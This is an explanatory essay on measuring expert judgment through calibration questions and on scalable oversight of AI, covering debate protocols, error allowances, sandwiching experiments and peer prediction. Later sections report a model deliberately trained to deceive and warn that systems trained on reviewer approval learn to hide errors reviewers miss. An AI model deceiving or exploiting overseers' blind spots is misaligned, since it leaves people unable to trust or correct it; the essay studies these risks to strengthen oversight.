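In Angelova and colleagues' study, one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm, and these judges had about as much experience as the rest. A court that chose its best judges by seniority would have missed them. It could have found them only by checking past decisions against what released defendants went on to do.

Some people conclude from cases like this that only performance shows who is an expert, because credentials and reputation don't measure skill at a particular judgment. Most fields have some questions with known answers, even if the most important ones have none. On this view, developers should test experts on the answerable questions and give those who do well more say on the rest. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly describe expertise as leading to superior performance that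 a person can reproduce.

Credentials don't guarantee accurate judgment, even within a person's own subject. In *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, Pope (2017) describes asking 208 academics who study decision making to forecast which incentives would make people work hardest at a keyboard task. The academics did fairly well, but by several measures no better than students and other non-experts.

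### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but mostly agreed. The paper concludes that experience produces trustworthy intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict what happens next, and the person must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

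Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of signs, some of which were new to the medical literature. Share prices don't meet the regularity condition, because if a publicly known sign predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

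Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. He would have done very well on any test scored against his own patients' outcomes.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that competence depends partly on the task as well as the person. In his review, he found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good with hard figures such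 as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the normal condition of professionals. This fits the evidence on physicians, who can be skilled at recognising a disease and still misjudge its probability after a test. Feedback may also explain why prisoners knew more than police officers about the signs of lying. Professionals can find it hard to tell where their skill ends, and their confidence in a judgment is an unreliable sign that it is right. But weather forecasters and engineers typically resist judging matters outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein note that people who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for their mistakes seem to know their limits. The nature of a task shows where to expect skill, but a particular expert has to be tested to find out whether they have it.

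### Cooke's Classical Model

The best-developed test of this kind is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, contaminated food and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. An analyst collects calibration questions, usually 10 to 15, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
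2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest number, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest.
3. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one.
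4. The analyst counts where the true values fell and calculates a p-value for the match with 5, 45, 45 and 5%. Cooke calls this the expert's statistical accuracy.
5. The analyst multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow intervals. The product sets the expert's weight, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight at all.
6. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can yet answer.

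One calibration question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer, from the inspection records, was 200.

To get the p-value, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing. The analyst then looks the result up in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. The p-value is roughly the chance that an expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would do at least this badly by luck.

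Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the four intervals. Six of the ten lie outside a range that should have held nine. The calculation gives

20 × [0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × 0.751 ≈ 15.0,

and a p-value of about 0.002. For another expert, the true values fall 0, 5, 4 and 1. The result is 1.5 and the p-value about 0.68, so this expert's probabilities fit the facts well.

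The score also detects errors that run in one direction. If an expert overestimates nearly everything, so that 5, 4, 1 and 0 of the true values fall in the four ranges from lowest to highest, the p-value is about 0.0003. Agreement among experts could never reveal this bias, but the test can because the true values don't come from the experts.

Statistical accuracy alone would let people pass by giving absurdly wide ranges. On ten questions, someone whose ranges contain every true value, split evenly around the middle number, still scores about 0.55. Informativeness is there to prevent this. It measures how far an expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over the whole plausible range:

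Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of that range taken up by interval i. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 earn 0.04, quantiles of 25, 50 and 75 earn 0.37, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 earn 1.15.

If the overconfident expert with the 3, 2, 2, 3 pattern gave ranges like the narrowest of these, the combined score would be 0.0018 × 1.15 ≈ 0.002. If the expert with the 0, 5, 4, 1 pattern gave ranges like the middle ones, the score would be 0.68 × 0.37 ≈ 0.25. The second expert would get about 120 times as much weight, because narrow ranges can't make up for missing the truth. In the usual version, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the best combined forecast on the calibration questions, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

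Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that an expert whose middle number was exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail under this score. By convention, an exact hit is placed in the lower middle interval, so the counts across the four intervals could be 1, 9, 0, 0, with a p-value of about 0.003. The score measures how well people describe their uncertainty, so a developer who only wants single correct answers might prefer another one.

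### How experts and weights performed

Most experts do badly on this test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. The usual threshold is a p-value of 0.05, and an expert with perfect probabilities would fall below it only about one time in 20. When Hemming and colleagues scored 58 people on 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find, 23 passed, and credentials would not have identified the best performers.

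The more important question is whether weighting experts by performance beats weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined this in the same 33 studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When the same questions set and tested the weights, performance weights had the better combined score in all but one study. On average (geometric mean), their score was 3.36 times as high as that of equal weights.

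That comparison is too easy, since a method will look good on the questions it was fitted to. Colson and Cooke therefore also split the calibration questions, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold out two, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weighting then showed what they call an out-of-sample penalty. Its statistical accuracy was 75% of that of equal weights, although its informativeness was about twice as high. Its combined score was still better, but by a factor of 1.44 instead of 3.36. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good.

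On new questions, weighting did better because it gave narrower ranges, but those ranges were slightly less trustworthy. Someone who mainly fears false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), an update with 49 studies and 530 experts, found the same pattern. Performance weights outperformed equal weights out of sample in 42 of the 49 studies, although their mean statistical accuracy was lower (0.43 versus 0.54). Their combined score was about 2.1 times that of equal weights where the panel's best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5, but only 1.2 times elsewhere. The method works by finding good experts, so it can do little for a panel without any. In seven of the original 33 studies, even the best expert failed the test.

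Most of the improvement in single estimates came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their probabilities, which any developer could do without testing anybody. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of experts' best guesses missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted forecast did, and by 1.46 times as much as an equally weighted forecast built from the experts' full ranges. The comparison used the calibration questions themselves, which favors the performance weights.

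### The dispute over weighting

Robert Clemen first asked whether performance weights would also work on new questions. He left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

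Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, and their average of 50% is correct. Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses make the first expert look four times as likely to be right, so the reweighted chance of tails is

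(4/5 × 0.2) + (1/5 × 0.8) = 0.32.

The test then scores this forecast against the omitted tail, for which equal weights would have given a probability of 0.5. Omitting a head causes the opposite error. Experts gain weight exactly when the omitted question is one they got wrong.

The objection is sound, but it applies to some extent whenever researchers split a fixed set of questions, including the 80% splits. Part of the measured penalty may therefore come from the method of testing. Short tests also make the weights unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues held out three questions at a time. Eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of them had all the weight in some splits and none in others.

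Other critics, including Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler, doubt that good scores reflect lasting differences between experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reply in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019) that supporters of equal weights have offered doubts without data. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

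This is good evidence that something about an expert persists from one question to the next, but it may not be knowledge of the subject. Someone who habitually gives wide ranges will score better than an overconfident colleague on almost any topic. That habit is valuable in a risk assessment, but it helps a developer less when they need to know whether a diagnosis is right.

### From answerable to unanswerable questions

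All these tests check whether skill carries over from one answerable question to another. Experts' answers matter most on questions without known answers, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe the true values for such questions. Cooke and colleagues also warn that if something specific to the calibration questions caused the differences between experts, their results might not extend to the questions of interest.

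Experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others (fractionated expertise), which is a reason to take that warning seriously. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and financial analysts may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. In the tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risks.

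Weighting experts by their test scores does harm if skill on the test doesn't carry over to the questions that matter. Suppose ten experts are equally good at those questions, and their errors are independent with variance σ². Averaging all ten equally leaves an error variance of σ²/10. If an irrelevant test gives two of them half the weight each, the variance is σ²/2, five times as large. Hemming and colleagues found "no a-priori guarantee of improvement" from performance weights, and for single estimates some of their weighted groups did worse than a typical individual.

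The method is safer the closer the calibration questions are to the real ones. Hemming and colleagues advise testers to write questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real ones, use the same format and ask about uncertainty, preferably with predictions of events that haven't happened yet. At least two people who know the field should review the questions. Asking about last year's infections from one food is a good test for an expert who will estimate next year's infections from a similar food. An AI safety researcher could predict which of two training methods reduced sycophancy more in an unpublished experiment. A correct prediction would be some reason to trust that researcher's view of a third method for reducing sycophancy, but a much weaker reason to trust their view of risks from systems that don't exist yet.

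A poor test result is probably more useful than a good one when the test questions differ from those the expert will later judge. If an expert's 90% ranges miss half the known values in their own field, we have little reason to trust their ranges where nobody can check them.

### Known-answer questions for data labellers

Companies that hire people to label data often slip in "gold questions", whose answers they already have, to catch careless workers. If experts wrote those answers from their own judgment, the gold questions can't catch an error the experts share. None of the studies of the Classical Model tested data labellers, so applying them to labelling is an inference.

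A test can screen out people who hold a false belief or select for them, depending on its answer key. In the earlier example of a false belief common in a profession, people who held it were right 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions affected by the belief, and an expert without it was right 85% of the time. Suppose a company uses five such questions and requires three correct answers. With a true answer key, about 97% of people without the false belief pass, and fewer than 1% of those with it. If the key repeats the false belief, about 99% of the people who hold it pass, and 3% of those who don't.

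Some gold questions should therefore cover points where evidence contradicts intuition, and their answers should come from outcome records or experiments. Research on doctors and police suggests a few such questions.

| Labelling task | Known-answer question | Source of the answer | Sign of the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading medical advice | Chance of cancer after a positive routine mammogram, for a woman of 45 with no symptoms or special risk factors | Published screening results (3–9%) | An answer near 50% |
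| Judging who needs a heart test | Share of untested emergency patients with given symptoms who had a cardiac event within 30 days | Hospital and death records | Too high with chest pain, too low without it |
| Judging whether a speaker is lying | Videos of people whom researchers told to lie or be honest | The researchers' instructions | Calling people liars because they look away |

A company should score these questions separately. Suppose it mixes five of them into a 100-question test and looks only at the total. People with the false belief would average about 81 correct answers and people without it 85. Luck alone moves an individual's total by three or four points, so the company could hardly tell from the total which group a person belongs to.

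The choice of cases also matters. Chest pain makes a heart attack more likely, so if a test included only patients whose chest pain was harmless, labellers would lose marks for using a good sign. Testers can avoid this by asking about rates in a whole group or picking cases at random. The questions should also be worded like the answers labellers will grade, because a labeller might reason correctly about counts of people but go wrong when those answers use percentages.

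Known answers also let a developer measure the error that a panel shares. The average answer minus the true value estimates the shared lean, b. For 25 labellers whose individual answers vary by 20 percentage points, this estimate is accurate to about 4 points. Looking at individual answers helps show whether everyone shares the lean. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' best guesses was 533, far above the true 200, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200. A minority of very high guesses probably raised the average, rather than a lean shared by everyone.

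Measuring the lean doesn't remove it, though. If every answer contains the same b, so does their weighted average, whatever the weights. Weighting helps only if some labellers lack the false belief. The test can then identify them, including the dissenter whom the Dawid–Skene model would rate as the least reliable of six. If everybody fails, the developer knows not to use the panel's answers on that subject but has nobody better to ask.

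Testers need to check the records behind the answers as carefully as any other outcome data. A question about which defendants reoffended would be a poor test if judges had jailed everyone who looked dangerous. Testers also need fresh questions, because labellers can look up or remember old answers, and someone who has memorised the mammogram figure may still overestimate the probability of the next disease they are asked about.

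Targeted questions catch only misconceptions that somebody already suspects. To find others, a company could test labellers on a random sample of cases with reliable outcomes from across the field and look for topics where most of them err in the same direction. This takes more work, since many of the questions will reveal no shared error, and it cannot cover topics that have no outcome records.

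## The view that oversight should be built to survive expert error

Some researchers start from the possibility that every available expert will fail a known-answer test. They assume that even carefully chosen human judges are systematically wrong about some questions, and that nobody knows which ones. They then look for a procedure that still reaches the right result, much as aircraft designers plan for an engine failure without knowing which engine will fail.

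AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this as an open problem. It considers how people can train a model that knows more than they do, when its outputs are objectively good or bad even if nobody can immediately tell which. Its suggestions include weighting ratings by the raters' confidence, pooling ratings, letting raters discuss before they rate, and giving them more time. Most of these refine the expert panel, so they reduce inconsistency between raters but not the errors they share. Weighting by confidence could make a shared error worse if raters who hold a false belief are more confident than those who disagree.

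### Debate and its limits

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two capable AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge decides who won. The judge may be unable to assess the whole answer, but each debater gains by exposing the other's weakest step, so the argument should narrow to a point the judge can assess. If an answer rests on 1,000 steps and one is wrong, the judge only has to look at the step the opponent attacks.

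In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards, while weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve. People also scored higher on related subtopics (58.4% against 50.6%), but the difference was far from statistically significant. Debate can therefore move people towards the truth, though these judges still got more than two in five answers wrong.

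A shared misconception can survive a debate if the argument narrows to the point people get wrong. Suppose one debater puts the chance of cancer after a positive routine mammogram at 5%, and the other says 50%. They agree on how much weight the test deserves, so the dispute comes down to the chance of cancer before the test. The first says 0.3% and the second says 5%. The median practitioner in Morgan and colleagues' survey put it at 5%, and a judge who agreed would pick the wrong winner. The honest debater could cite published figures, but the judge would have to trust them over professional experience.

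Mathematical work on debate offers firmer assurances under stronger assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems that are "sufficiently stable", meaning roughly that small changes in the inputs don't overturn the result. But formal analyses of debate have treated the human's judgments as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Such a proof shows that the debate reaches the answer the human would have reached after answering every sub-question. If the human would have started from 5%, the debate is guaranteed to reach 50%.

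### An allowance for unknown errors

Irving, then chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, tried to remove this weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He models the human as an oracle, H, that takes a question x and returns an answer, and the debate as a procedure that puts some questions to H and combines the answers. He supposes that this procedure would be safe if the human never erred, or erred only at random, but is unsafe in practice because the human errs systematically.

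He then assumes that such errors are limited in number, though nobody knows where they are:

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving also lets Bob pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice then wins if and only if she has an argument that survives any such set of changes.

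The rule protects against false claims because the human makes at most ε mistakes, and Bob can use the allowance to correct them all. He doesn't need to know which answers are mistaken, since any changes that defeat Alice are enough.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 10 answers. Alice claims that a chatbot's medical advice is safe. Her argument depends on the human's answers to 21 questions, and she wins if more than half of them support her. The correct answers support her on only 10 questions, so her claim should fail. But the human has a misconception that affects 10 of the other 11 questions, and answers those 10 in her favour. Alice would win 20 to 1 if Bob couldn't overwrite any answers, but he overwrites those 10 and she loses 11 to 10.

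True claims can lose as well. If Alice's case depends on a chain of three answers that must all go her way, Bob can defeat it by changing one. If 19 answers support her, Bob can change ten and she loses 10 to 9. With 21 she wins, but only if the human makes no mistakes against her. To guarantee a win when the human may wrongly reject ten of her points and Bob may overwrite another ten, she needs 41 independent points in her favour. This protection requires redundancy, which many sound arguments lack. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that has to prove its answer, also relies on a robustness assumption. It suggests that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, but leaves open which realistic oversight tasks meet the requirement.

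In practice, Bob also can't list a decision for every question that might come up, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins. For each question, the organisers ask this copy whether to reject the human's answer, then reset it so that it remembers nothing. They can check that it stays within the allowance by testing it on a random sample from μ. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

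Real debaters also have limited ability, so they could probably exploit only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. This limit may protect less against shared misconceptions than against scattered mistakes, because a short description such as "questions about the chance of disease after a positive test" can cover many errors.

### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters choose

The fraction ε depends on which questions are counted, which could be the questions people normally face or those that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. These two sets may be very different, because a debater who has learned to win will steer towards subjects on which people are easy to persuade.

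Suppose human judges usually get an odd type of question wrong, and this type makes up 0.5% of ordinary questions but 80% of those that come up in debates. If the 1% allowance is measured over ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite every answer of this type. Neither false nor true claims can then win by relying on these answers, and the developer may be left with few usable results. If the allowance is measured over the questions in the debates, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers, although the human gets most of them wrong. The method's assumption then fails, and false claims get through.

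Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. Developers can observe the questions that come up in debates by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In either case, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions is still an assumption.

A comment on the post illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program. If Bob can choose which answers to overwrite after hearing the topic, he can overwrite all the relevant ones, and Alice can prove only what she could have proved without the oracle.

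### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online discussions of AI alignment, asked Irving how anyone would choose ε. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But Dai objected that, for many of the questions a developer would ask the human, there is no source of true answers to compare with the human's.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on more expert teams who take longer. Comparing ordinary judges' answers with such a team's on questions drawn from μ would give some idea of ε, although μ is itself hard to know. The second was that the developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

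Comparing ordinary judges with a more expensive team reveals only the errors that the team corrects. Suppose the judges get 2% of questions wrong through slips, which the team corrects, and another 4% wrong through a misconception that the team shares. The two groups will disagree on 2% of questions, so a developer who sets ε at 2% will have allowed for only a third of the judges' errors.

Whether more expensive experts help depends on what the money buys. Seniority barely helped the clinicians and judges in the earlier surveys, so senior members of the same profession would probably have confirmed their colleagues' answers. But memory researchers doubted repression more than therapists did, and clinicians reasoned better when given counts of people. Money spent on a different kind of expert, a better presentation of the problem or a search of outcome records could reveal a shared error,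 because each adds something the original experts lacked.

Where true answers are known, a developer can use them to measure judges' error rate. If judges answer 300 randomly chosen questions with known answers and get none wrong, their error rate on that kind of question is probably below 1%, since a higher rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. This is a reasonable way to set ε for those questions, but it doesn't answer Dai's objection, which was about questions without known answers.

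Under the second reply, the developer finds the largest ε that still lets the system do useful work, but that number doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If work stalls above 2% and people are wrong 6% of the time, the developer will settle on 2% or less and get no sign that it is too low.

### What happened when people supervised models

Few experiments have tested whether people can oversee a system that knows more than they do. The best-known early one is the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

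| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did clearly better than either the model or the participants alone. The trial was small, with four participants and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth participant from each task because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers wouldn't. On the exam questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

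Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and think that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On the exam questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns of conversation when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. The participants gave a more complicated explanation, crediting their success to strategies such as cross-examining the model.

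A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any oversight. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and would score about 55 by guessing the rest. The model is right on 65% of questions, whether or not the person knows them. By answering the 40 and copying the model on the other 60, the person scores 40 + 39 = 79 without catching any of the model's mistakes.

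If some of what the person "knows" is false, the strategy will do worse than accepting every answer from a good enough model. Suppose five of the 40 answers are misconceptions. With the original model, the pair scores 74, still well ahead of either alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 35 + 57 = 92, while accepting all the model's answers would score 95.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. People talk longer about hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so much the same pattern would appear in the transcripts even if cross-examination helped. The pattern was absent from the story questions, where the strategy could not work because nobody could know the answer beforehand. But people working with the model did just as well on those questions, so checking against the text probably helped there.

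Recchia and colleagues also ran new experiments. In the main one, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, revised the probability, researched online for about 20 minutes and revised the probability again. They knew GPT-4's answers were right most of the time but not always; 75% were right. Half the participants also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

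The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. After hours of research, both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. For the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested points would have led a layperson towards the truth.

Online research raised people's confidence even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its correct ones. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," after finding nothing to dispute a wrong answer.

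Finding no contradiction is some evidence in favour of an answer, but how much depends on how likely the search was to turn one up. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a layperson's research exposes a wrong answer one time in ten. After a fruitless search, the chance that the answer is right is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 0.77.

So 20 minutes of looking should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

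These participants were laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues caution that expert judges or stronger methods, such as a full debate, might do better. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who read one argument for each option did about as well as the model alone (73% against 75%), while those who only chatted with the model did significantly worse (69%). Recchia and colleagues also know of no published test in which people using an oversight method beat people who consulted a leading model for its own best answer. The later debate experiment doesn't settle this, because its main result compares people with their own earlier beliefs.

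People with credentials supplied the answer keys for all of these experiments. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields for testing oversight methods. Experts marked which solutions were flawed and, in most cases, where the flaw lay. As in sandwiching, an error that all the experts share would go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends, which avoids some of this problem.

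### Modelling the evaluator's false beliefs

Feedback from evaluators with false beliefs could still be useful if a developer knew what those beliefs were. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a well-known failure in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using approval from people who watched on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, and people approved. Taking that approval at face value would mean rewarding the hand for hovering in front of the ball. But someone who knows the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can conclude that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

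Lang and Forré describe a person's feedback as

feedback = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the values the person places on various features of the behaviour, and c₁, c₂ and so on are how far the person *believes* each feature is present. The quantity that training should reward is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are how far the features really are present. A developer who knows the beliefs can work out the values from the feedback and then apply them to the facts.

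The same reasoning would apply to a doctor who approves of a chatbot's claim that a positive mammogram means a 50% chance of cancer. If the doctor values accuracy and believes the figure is accurate, the developer should reward the chatbot for giving the correct figure, which is lower.

Sometimes the feedback fits more than one set of values. Suppose raters believe that every familiar-sounding figure is accurate and every unfamiliar one is wrong. Then c₁ and c₂ are always equal, and the raters' feedback reveals only the sum v₁ + v₂, so nobody could tell from it whether they want accuracy or familiarity. Lang and Forré prove conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. Their practical proposal requires, among other things, that people recognise each possible kind of fault at least some of the time, so a doctor who spots inaccurate figures in other areas of medicine might satisfy this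 requirement.

Finding out what people believe is harder. Lang and Forré suggest asking a capable AI model to read each case as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model in the human's place. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper reports no experiments.

The approach is also risky because it lets a system discount human disapproval by attributing it to confusion. If the model of the doctor's beliefs is wrong, training will treat a correct objection as a mistake. To check the model, the developer needs an independent way to tell who is right about the mammogram, which is the problem the method was meant to avoid.

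### Scoring answers without a key

Peer prediction is meant to reward good answers when nobody has the correct ones. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. In the accompanying slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3.

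In 1982, a question on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around a circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the two radii. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius. The person who set the question got it wrong, so the experts' answer key contained the popular mistake.

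Each person now gives an answer and guesses what somebody else will say. People who answer 3 expect others to answer 3. Somebody who has worked out that the answer is 4 can probably see the trap and also expects others to answer 3. When the two are paired, only the person who answered 4 predicts the other's answer correctly. The simplest version of the method treats this as evidence that this person knows more. It can therefore identify a lone dissenter as the best-informed member of a group, whereas the Dawid–Skene model in the earlier example ranked the dissenter last.

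But a person who mistakenly answers 7, and knows that most people say 3, passes the same test. People with eccentric opinions often know what everyone else thinks. Predicting other people's answers well shows that someone is well informed only if everyone is honest, starts from the same background beliefs and reasons correctly from the evidence.

In the full method, participants don't make predictions themselves. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with sight of another participant's answer. The second participant earns

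log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If seeing the second answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is about −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using these scores. The retraining recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. The usual alternative, in which one model grades another's answers, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times as large as the judge. Peer prediction worked better as the gap in size grew. One explanation they offer is that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and further lowers the score of the model that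 gave it.

The method has known weaknesses. When two or more participants in a group of four were deceptive, one predictor gave the deceptive answers higher scores than the honest ones, although a much smaller predictor did better. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with better scores tended to be less accurate. Popular misconceptions may be one reason. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' background beliefs agree less outside the sciences.

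For shared misconceptions, the deeper limit is that the theory shows only that participants do best by reporting what they believe. Even that requires that they all start from the same background beliefs or that the group is large and varied enough. A doctor who says "50%" and means it is reporting honestly, even if the figure is wrong. The experiments set honest models against deceptive ones, so they don't show how the method would perform with an honest majority who hold a false belief and a few people who know better.

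### Training against human reviewers

All of these proposals become harder to apply once a developer trains a system on people's approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), which Irving co-wrote, considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on making their successors safe. It argues that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because people are bad at judging some of the tasks involved, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

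Debate and similar methods split such a task into smaller ones, but some of these still require the same kind of judgment, and someone has to combine the results. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5%. The paper lists reviewers' shared biases among the sources of such hidden connections between errors, and argues that existing oversight methods cannot handle them satisfactorily.

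The paper's central worry is that agents trained on human reviewers' approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

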